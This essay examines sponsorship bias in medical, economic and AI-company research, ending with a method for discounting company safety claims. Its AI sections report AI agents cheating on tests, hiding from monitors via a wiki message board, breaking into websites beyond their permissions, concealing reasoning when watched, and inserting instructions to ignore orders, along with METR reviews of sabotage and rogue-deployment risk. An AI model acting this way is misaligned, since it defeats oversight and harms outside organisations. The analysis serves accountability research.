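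None of these figures isolates bias, because companies also choose which drugs to test. Suppose that honest trials are favourable for 80% of promising drugs and 40% of unpromising ones. If companies pick promising drugs three quarters of the time and universities pick them half the time, 70% of company trials and 60% of university trials will be favourable. The odds ratio is then about 1.6, which is larger than the measured figure for randomised trials, even though every trial in the example is honest.

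Oostrom finds that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. Her estimate excludes the effects of both choices. But a sponsor can mislead readers by choosing a weak competitor, so a reader who doesn't notice that choice needs to discount the results more than her figures suggest.

Evidence from economics is much scarcer. Barrios and colleagues found only two studies that measure the effect of conflicts of interest on economists' results. One, by Fabo and colleagues in 2021, looked at research on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with an author from a central bank reported a significant effect on economic output, compared with half of the other papers. On a standardised scale, the average peak effect was 0.28 in the central bank papers and 0.11 in the others. The other study, by Asatryan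 and colleagues in 2020, found that estimates of how much public spending boosts the economy were a third larger in government-funded projects. Both studies compare groups of papers, so differences in data and methods may explain part of the gap.

### How much of the effect comes from missing trials

A company can get better results by designing its trials differently or by publishing only those with favorable results. Oostrom finds little sign that design matters. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in size, length, dosage and the severity of patients' illness. The differences she could measure explain about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the 95% interval runs up to 45%, and she had no data on features such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

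She finds much stronger evidence of selective publication. Her data include 77 trials that never appeared in a journal. A trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published if the sponsored drug's lead was one standard deviation larger. For unsponsored drugs the figure was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more trials are probably missing, since only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. When she assumed three missing trials for every trial in her data, all resembling the unpublished ones, the sponsorship effect fell by about 90%. When she applied this ratio only to the unpublished trials, it fell by about 50%.

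The 90% estimate assumes that the 77 known trials are typical of a much larger number that nobody has seen, and that every registered trial produced results, though some may never have finished. Still, the finding fits Sterne's view, from the dispute over whether quality ratings should include funding, that the main problem is which trials readers get to see.

If so, registration should help. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published before the change and about 0.07 in those published after. Among registered trials it was close to zero, but only 12% of Oostrom's sample was registered, so this second comparison is less certain.

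She does not claim that registration alone caused the fall. The United States passed a law in 2007 requiring companies to report results, and attitudes to openness were changing too. Even now, only about a quarter of registered trials report results. Most of the antidepressants and antipsychotics that doctors prescribe were approved before 2005, based on trials from the period when the effect was larger.

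Oostrom also estimates what would change if everyone discounted sponsored trials correctly. Regulators approved 23 of the 30 drugs in her sample. If each drug had looked 0.17 standard deviations less effective, she estimates that regulators would have approved about two fewer and that doctors would have written 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

These are rough figures, and the one for approvals seems especially doubtful. Regulators receive reports on trials that journals never publish, so selective publication should mislead them less than it misleads doctors. The 18% figure assumes that larger sponsorship effects led to more prescriptions, but as Oostrom acknowledges, companies may instead have had more reason to seek good results for drugs they expected to sell well.

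### Do doctors discount sponsored trials?

Oostrom's estimates also assume that doctors and regulators do not already allow for funding. The best-known experiment on this, which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012, suggests that doctors do. Kesselheim's team sent about 500 American internists descriptions of hypothetical trials of new drugs. The doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had. They discounted industry trials of both high and low rigour, which prompted Drazen's editorial telling them to believe the data.

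Doctors who are half as willing to prescribe a drug may find the trial only slightly less believable. If many of them were only just persuaded that the drug was worth prescribing, a small drop in confidence could change a large share of their decisions.

Later experiments found much weaker reactions. For a French trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. They prepared three versions of each summary: one that didn't mention funding, one that named the funder, and one that also disclosed the authors' conflicts of interest. Each of 354 general practitioners read one summary and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the conflicts were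 disclosed as well. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the trial was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results are consistent with a fall of up to 1.3 points when both funder and conflicts were disclosed.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Some versions disclosed industry funding. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The results rule out a fall of more than about half a point. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence the results of a study, the same psychiatrists rated their agreement at an average of 8 out of 10.

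These results may conflict less than they seem to. Kesselheim's experiment compared company funding with government funding. The French and Dutch experiments compared company funding with no stated funder, and a doctor who sees no funder may assume that a company paid, since industry funds an estimated 70% of trials. If she finds a sponsored trial 60% as credible as an independent one, she should give a trial with no stated funder 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72% of full credibility. Learning that a company paid then lowers this to 60%, a fall of only a sixth. If she had assumed that 90% of trials were sponsored, the fall would be 6%, which neither the French nor the Dutch experiment could have detected.

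Anticipation of this kind probably does not explain everything. A fall of a sixth from a rating of 4.76 would be about 0.8 points, which is too large to be consistent with the Dutch results.

The psychiatrists rated favourable results 0.81 points less credible than unfavourable ones, and the gap was about the same whoever had funded the study. A reader worried about selective sharing would be most suspicious of favourable results from a company. The psychiatrists discounted those results, but they discounted favourable results from independent researchers about as much.

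### From a fall in trust to a discount

Barrios and colleagues tried to measure how much readers discount research, mainly in economics, for conflicts of interest. They surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one from leading research networks. Each person read nine short scenarios. Each scenario described a finding, such as that supermarket mergers are good for shoppers, and the researchers asked how far the reader believed it. They then disclosed a possible conflict of interest and asked how this changed the reader's trust. They varied the details of the scenarios at random.

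On average, disclosing a conflict reduced trust by 28%. Barrios and colleagues calculated this figure from phrases that respondents chose, counting "somewhat" reduced trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" reduced trust as a fall of 50%. When they used the language model GPT-4 Omni to convert the same phrases, the results were 50% and 75%. The ranking of different conflicts is therefore more reliable than the size of any one fall.

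The largest fall in trust, 52%, came from a vignette about digital payments in which a credit card company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper before anyone else saw it. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12%. It makes sense to care about this, because a company that can hold back a paper can choose which results readers see.

The amount of money mattered much less. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that bias comes less from researchers selling their conclusions than from motivated reasoning, in which people who want a particular answer find weak evidence for it more convincing. But the survey measured what readers believe about researchers, which may not match how researchers behave.

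A fall of 28% understates the discount for the same reason that the French and Dutch results might. Readers who expect some papers to have conflicts have already lowered their trust before they learn about this one. Let *r* be the fall in trust and *s* the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. The discount is then

discount = r / (1 − s × (1 − r))

Barrios and colleagues found a potential conflict in 39% of the papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023. With s = 0.39 and r = 0.28, the discount is 39%. As a check, if readers give full trust to papers without conflicts and 61% trust to papers with them, their average trust before any disclosure is 0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100 = 85%. Disclosing a conflict then lowers trust from 85% to 61%, a fall of 28%. In a second journal, 29% of papers had conflicts, which would make the discount 35%. The discount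 was 58% for the company with a right to review.

A discount of 39% in this sense is harsher than it sounds, because it reduces the reader's whole final belief, not just the change in it. Suppose she gives a hypothesis a prior of 0.5, and a study then supports it. Studies of this kind detect 80% of real effects and give false alarms 5% of the time. If the authors have no conflict of interest, she should end up at 0.94. A reader who takes 39% off that ends up at 0.57. The study then moves her by 0.07 instead of 0.44, which removes more than four fifths of its influence.

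The 58% discount would take her to 0.40, below her prior of 0.5. This can't happen in the model that Barrios and colleagues use. Even if the company would have allowed only a favourable paper to appear, she should stay at 0.5, which is a discount of 47%. A 58% discount would fit the model only if her prior were below about 0.38. Otherwise, either the respondents overreacted or the conversion from phrases to percentages exaggerated their reaction.

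### Do people reason correctly about motives?

A reader can misjudge how much to discount evidence and still reason sensibly about when to discount it. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested this in two experiments with 626 and 555 American adults. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card and receives a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was better for them than other cards. Two further scenarios concerned buying a house and taking a medicine.

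The experiments compared these answers with a Bayesian model. In the model, the adviser cares partly about her own reward and partly about the listener's:

adviser's goal = benevolence × listener's reward + (1 − benevolence) × adviser's reward

An adviser tends to recommend whatever best serves her goal, and the listener infers from the recommendation what the card is probably worth. A large bonus for recommending the card could also explain the recommendation, so the listener learns less about the card. The bonus should matter less if the adviser cares about the listener, because a loving partner would not recommend a bad card for $10.

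Participants' answers followed this pattern closely. In each scenario, their average answers across the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, explained the individual answers about equally well.

The second experiment separated the two explanations by having the adviser and the listener share the bonus. A larger bonus then also benefited the listener, so the model predicted that it would *increase* her trust, while the simple rule still predicted a fall. Trust rose, which suggests that people do not automatically distrust anyone who stands to gain. However, the experimenters had explained that the rewards went together and excluded 83 people who did not understand this, whereas readers of real research have to work out for themselves whether a company's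 interests match their own.

Neither experiment shows that people discount by the right amount. The experimenters fitted the model to participants' answers, so it could match a discount that was too large or too small. The advisers could also recommend anything, whereas a company that shares results selectively says only true things. In the disclosure experiments described earlier, receivers knew the sender's motive but still guessed too high. People may be better at suspecting a motive than at working out how it affects the evidence.

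Respondents to the economics survey made some similar mistakes. One vignette described a study that used a ride-sharing company's data to test whether such a company benefits a city. Trust fell by 27% if the result favoured the industry, but also by 13% if it did not. A company has no reason to invent or select results that hurt it, so its interest does not justify the 13% fall. Some respondents may have disliked data that nobody else could check.

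In another vignette, someone who had written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth later wrote a paper on the subject. Economists trusted the paper 4% more if it contradicted the book and 5% less if it agreed, which is roughly how a reader should treat a statement against interest. Members of the public trusted it 19% less either way.

Economists reduced their trust less when the conflicted author wrote about their own speciality. When an expert witness who had earned $400,000 from a private company wrote about mergers, economists who study competition reduced their trust by 23% and financial economists by 39%. When a consultant who had earned $1 million wrote about a trading strategy, financial economists reduced theirs by 15% and competition economists by 36%. Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts are too lenient with close colleagues. They argue that specialists had not already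 allowed for the conflicts, because their initial trust was no lower than other economists'. But specialists may also know better how much such payments influence work in their field, and the survey does not show which group's judgement was more accurate.

### Is the discount the right size?

We can judge the size of readers' discounts by comparing them with the discount that the measured bias would justify. The table shows this justified discount, calculated with the model that Barrios and colleagues use and their figures for medical research. As before, the reader has a prior of 0.5, and a favourable study without a conflict would raise her belief to 0.94. We assume that the whole difference between sponsored and unsponsored studies is bias, and that bias turns the same fraction of unfavourable results into favourable ones whether or not the hypothesis is true.

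| Kind of study | Odds ratio | Belief after a favourable sponsored study | Justified discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 0.85 | 10% |
| All kinds combined | 1.39 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Studies of drug costs | 2.09 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 0.52 | 45% |

Oostrom's estimates fall within this range. A sponsored drug's chance of a significant result rises from about 24% to about 34%, an odds ratio of about 1.6, which would justify a discount of about 18%. The 2003 odds ratio of 4 would justify a discount of 35%.

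By this measure, the average discount of 39% that survey respondents applied is too large for randomised drug trials and about right for observational studies. The survey mostly concerned economics, where many studies are observational, so the discount may be close to right on average. But respondents did not seem to adjust for the kind of study. Their trust fell by more than 40% in the two vignettes about science, one of which concerned a drug, and by 30% in those about economics.

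Barrios and colleagues consider the discounts broadly justified. For their closest test, they put Fabo and colleagues' findings on central-bank papers into their model and calculate that trust should fall by 16% when readers learn of the conflict of interest. They compare this with a 14.5% fall in their survey for an expert witness who had worked for the US Department of Justice, which, like a central bank, is a public body.

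The match is weaker than it looks. The 14.5% is the average of two results, a fall of 8% when the vignette did not mention the witness's pay and 21% when it did. The predicted 16% is also uncertain because it assumes that conflicted researchers turn half of their unfavourable results into favourable ones. In the model, this would make 71% of central-bank papers favourable, but all of them were. To match that, the researchers would have to turn every unfavourable result favourable, and the predicted fall would be 26%.

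Two other checks compare the survey with other judgments rather than with actual bias. GPT-4 Omni gave answers close to the economists', which is unsurprising for a model trained on human writing. Leuz and colleagues found in 2023 that disclosing industry ties made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear in a list of recommended research for family doctors. That reaction is smaller than the one in the survey, and may be more realistic because the people choosing the papers were making real decisions.

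Whether readers discount too much or too little therefore seems to depend on how they learn about the conflict. People discount drug research more than the average bias warrants when they have just read a disclosure and are asked how it changes their trust. Doctors who see the funder's name at the bottom of a summary barely react to it. The second situation is closer to ordinary reading, so discounting too little may be the more common mistake in practice.

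A discount that is correct on average can be badly wrong for a particular study. If selective publication causes most of the sponsorship effect, results that barely reached significance need the most correction, as in Andrews and Kasy's method. A small, unregistered company trial with a marginal result therefore deserves a heavy discount, while a large, registered one with a decisive result deserves very little. The doctors in Kesselheim's study were right to be wary of industry trials but should have been less wary of the rigorous ones.

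## What is known about bias in AI companies' safety research?

Oostrom could measure sponsorship bias in psychiatry because different funders had tested the same drugs hundreds of times. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI safety that matches company-funded and independent findings about the same models. The available evidence is patchier. It consists of a few reports of research that companies held back, some outside reviews of their safety claims, and a growing list of incidents made public by the companies or by others. To interpret any of it, readers first need to know which results the companies would like them to believe.

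### Which results help an AI company?

Reassuring results are the most obvious ones to suspect of bias, since a company that finds its model safe can release and sell it. Many critics think the companies also gain by frightening people. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear to win rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

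Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that the California safety law his company had supported exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers.

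Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the argument resumed in August 2026. Sacks repeated his charge, and the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

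Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. If warnings turn the public against AI, they cost the whole industry money, including Anthropic. Anthropic could still profit if its rivals bore most of the cost, but then its financial interest in raising alarm would be the difference between a gain and a loss that are both large and uncertain.

Other critics have described different gains. In October 2026, Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* argued that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, quoted two more critics. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the leading companies were courting investors before going public and using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker,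 who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military uses of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks all of these stories are clearly false. He notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry, so a stake he acquired later cannot explain what he said then. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.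 Several people have also made sacrifices to leave AI companies and give warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is good evidence that the worry is sincere and does not depend on working for an AI company. It is less relevant to the charge of regulatory capture, because a person can believe in a danger and still favour the remedy that suits his business. Kokotajlo believes in the danger but distrusts the companies' talk about it. He told the Associated Press that the talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

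Most of the people dismissing the warnings have stakes too, so a reader who discounts the warnings for that reason has the same reason to discount the dismissals. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Baker is an investor. Jensen Huang, who agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarmism, runs the company that sells most AI developers their chips. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers" of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

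All of this concerns general statements about where AI is heading, not findings that a company's own model has misbehaved. For those findings, the companies' conduct is more informative than their critics' theories. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) took over a German website and used it to swap ways of cheating on tests. If frightening behaviour were good advertising, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publish this, but it said nothing until journalists reported it in September. This suggests that a company may gain from the message that AI in general is powerful and dangerous, but would prefer readers not to hear about its own products' failures.

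### What the companies control

Outsiders can pay to test a released model, but they need the company's permission to study a model before its release, read its unedited reasoning or learn how the company's staff use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, obtained this kind of access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

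METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access to models and free usage. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who said that groups like METR want to "remain in the company's good graces" so that they can continue their work. METR can lose its access, so it has an interest in keeping it.

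Companies also have a large say in who examines them and how. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants or aviation. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, said the companies were promising to write their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, a research lab that does such evaluations, so he too has a stake in how AI companies are evaluated.

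The companies' control over publication is harder to document because outsiders can't read the research that is withheld. Three reports from 2025 describe this control from inside the companies.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them.

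In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research.

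The third report does not directly concern AI. In November 2025 Reuters described court filings in which American school districts alleged that Meta had shut down a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

These accounts come from employees, former employees and parties to a lawsuit, some of whom have grievances, and the companies dispute them. The accounts don't show how often companies withhold research. The DeepMind account is the most useful for guessing how a company decides what to publish, because it includes a blocked paper that would have embarrassed a rival. If it is accurate, DeepMind was avoiding trouble in general as well as protecting Gemini, so whether a paper flatters the company doesn't fully determine whether it gets published.

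### Company figures and outside figures

If companies inflate their results, outsiders who repeat the tests should get lower numbers. Most such comparisons concern what models can do, and very few concern whether the models are safe.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores it had measured for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the first score to compare models, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the second score. The 37-point difference comes entirely from the test settings, so a company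 that is free to choose them could truthfully report either score.

The other comparison involves a rival's model, OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic reported that it scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work with a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, reported 60%. Anthropic would gain if readers thought less of Astra, but the gap is too small to be much evidence of bias, because chance alone would typically move a score of 60% by about five points on a test with 100 tasks.

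There is clearer evidence of selective reporting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would, by luck alone, overstate their quality by about two standard errors on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of Meta's gain would have been genuine, but a reader who saw only the final ranking could not tell how much.

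Outsiders can seldom check an AI company's safety claims against independent measurements. Anyone can rerun a coding benchmark on a released model, but a claim such as "this model is very unlikely to sabotage our research" rests on the company's internal tests, monitoring records and staff opinions. Outsiders can only review the company's argument for such a claim.

### What outside reviewers found

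METR has published the most detailed reviews of this kind, mainly of reports by Anthropic. In one review, METR agreed with a safety claim but found the evidence offered for it inadequate.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model passed most of Anthropic's tests of this ability nearly every time, so those tests were no longer informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

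METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that the company would use it to decide whether to rule out a high level of risk. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
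- Five of the 16 did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and did not contact the other eleven.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

The third problem is a kind of selection within a single study. If two people had misread the question in a way that made the model look dangerous, and two others in a way that made it look harmless, following up only on the alarming answers would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It considered the coarse answer options a more serious problem.

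METR also doubted that the survey supported the conclusion. Ruling out full automation would not rule out an enormous speed-up in AI development, which could still happen if humans chose the direction of research and a model wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) writes in its executive summary that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. A reader who hears only that an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic would therefore get the right impression of the risk but overestimate Anthropic's report, which contributed little to METR's agreement.

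In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine the people using it, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

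Even a company that tests honestly and publishes everything will report overly favourable results if its model behaves well only during tests. An outside reviewer who reruns the same tests will get the same misleading results.

METR (2026) says that Anthropic gave it the unredacted sabotage report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR then assessed the cuts Anthropic had made for the public version, including whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's. Anthropic had allowed a similar review of a pilot report in 2025, for which METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic said then that the report's authors largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern.

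The contracts gave the companies more power than they used. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of automated research, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the review. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared.

Companies could not block the publication of METR's four-company report, but each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose that the company had taken part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but a reader cannot know whether another company started and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

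Even so, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. METR's dependence on the companies evidently did not prevent it from reaching conclusions unwelcome to them, although it may have softened the details.

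OpenAI set tighter limits on outside investigators in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. It invited two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Nolan, the investigators had a few days in OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly one week of events. The terms excluded a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had also failed to release the agents' logs to Congress.

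Sometimes there is no outside review. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

Existing reviews arrive late. METR published its criticisms of the February report in May. By then Anthropic had a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

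### Who reported the bad news first?

Earlier examples suggested that readers should give nearly full weight to a company's report of its own failure. AI companies published several such reports in 2026. How much these reports show about a company's candour depends on whether it disclosed the failure before others could.

| What happened | When | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Six cases of OpenAI models misbehaving in training or tests | October 2025 to August 2026 | OpenAI, on September 16 |
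| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Independent researchers and Reuters, in early September |
| OpenAI agents probed three data sites for weaknesses | May 25 to June 21 | Transluce, on September 23 |
| An OpenAI agent obtained files from an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | The Australian government, on September 23 |
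| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, on July 16; OpenAI confirmed its agents' role later that month |
| OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models | Before release | OpenAI, on September 3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made disclosures that customers and regulators could hold against them. Anthropic announced in July that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of them had run on 15 systems. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites OpenAI's admission, on the day it launched Astra, that the new model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. But Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when journalists and politicians had begun asking about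 such incidents, and some of the breaches were already months old. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

The wiki case gives the best view of how a company decides what to disclose. According to Nolan, the agents used a nearly abandoned programming site as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. They shared tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. Nightingale, a collective of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and inferred that staff had discovered it and shut it down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured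 anyone.

NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's explanation that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The explanation may be sincere, but it would make a convenient rule for a company to adopt. If a company doesn't report new cases of a known kind of misbehaviour, readers learn that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

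The law did little to force disclosure. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but did not say when. Nolan writes that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed do not apply to this kind of event.

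OpenAI responded to the criticism by publishing its own rule, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a limit of six business days for simple cases, 12 for those that need a little investigation, and no fixed limit for complex ones. The most serious cases are likely to be complex, so the deadlines may not apply to the cases readers most want them to cover.

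The framework came with the six reports listed in the table. In one, a model inserted instructions to ignore OpenAI's orders and conceal cheating. OpenAI said that the reports were not a comprehensive account, did not reflect the full range or severity of cases, and should not be used to estimate how often models misbehave. They can't support such an estimate because readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI chose the six from ten cases or from 1,000.

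Outside researchers cannot supply the missing total, because they find only what leaves public traces. Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that agents had edited a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and that their requests for FBI crime statistics had turned up in the public visitor log of Vanderbilt University's website. Transluce found its three cases among scans that a free web security service makes public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the agents had also tried to register an account with that service, which would have let them make their scans private. Transluce therefore could not rule out successful attacks that it could not see.

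For the same reason, the large number of OpenAI cases does not show that OpenAI's models behave worse than other companies'. Its agents often used names that mentioned the company, and once researchers had found one group, they knew what to look for. Another company's agents might have left fewer clues, or nobody may have searched for them. Testers whom the companies had chosen to work with also made some of the discoveries. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed two unauthorised actions by agents running on an OpenAI model during security tests, and OpenAI's own contractor, Irregular, found a separate incident.

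Outside accusers can exaggerate or be wrong. Transluce said that the activity it had found was minor and that it had no evidence of a successful attack. This is more credible because a worse story would have brought the lab more attention. The Medicare case is less clear. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the agent obtained the files on June 18 and that OpenAI told the responsible Australian agency on September 10, 12 weeks later. Australia's prime minister said that the agent had found a way around blocks to reach non-public files. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may just have followed the site's directions.

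The Australian government has an interest in showing that it was hacked rather than that it left its files open, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its agent followed directions rather than broke in. The agent's activity logs could show which account is closer to the truth, but neither side has released them.

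## How could a reader set a discount for an AI company's safety result?

Without a measured sponsorship effect for AI safety research, a reader can't look up a discount for a company's result. She can still work one out from what the company could have done before announcing it:

1. State exactly what the company claims to have found.
2. Decide which result would favour the company.
3. List the choices it could have made after seeing results.
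4. Estimate how many tests it could have run without reporting them.
5. Calculate the likelihood ratio under each plausible selection rule and under a mixture of them.
6. Look for an outside check, meaning a test by someone who does not share the company's interest and does not let it choose the result.
7. Report a range of beliefs instead of a single number.

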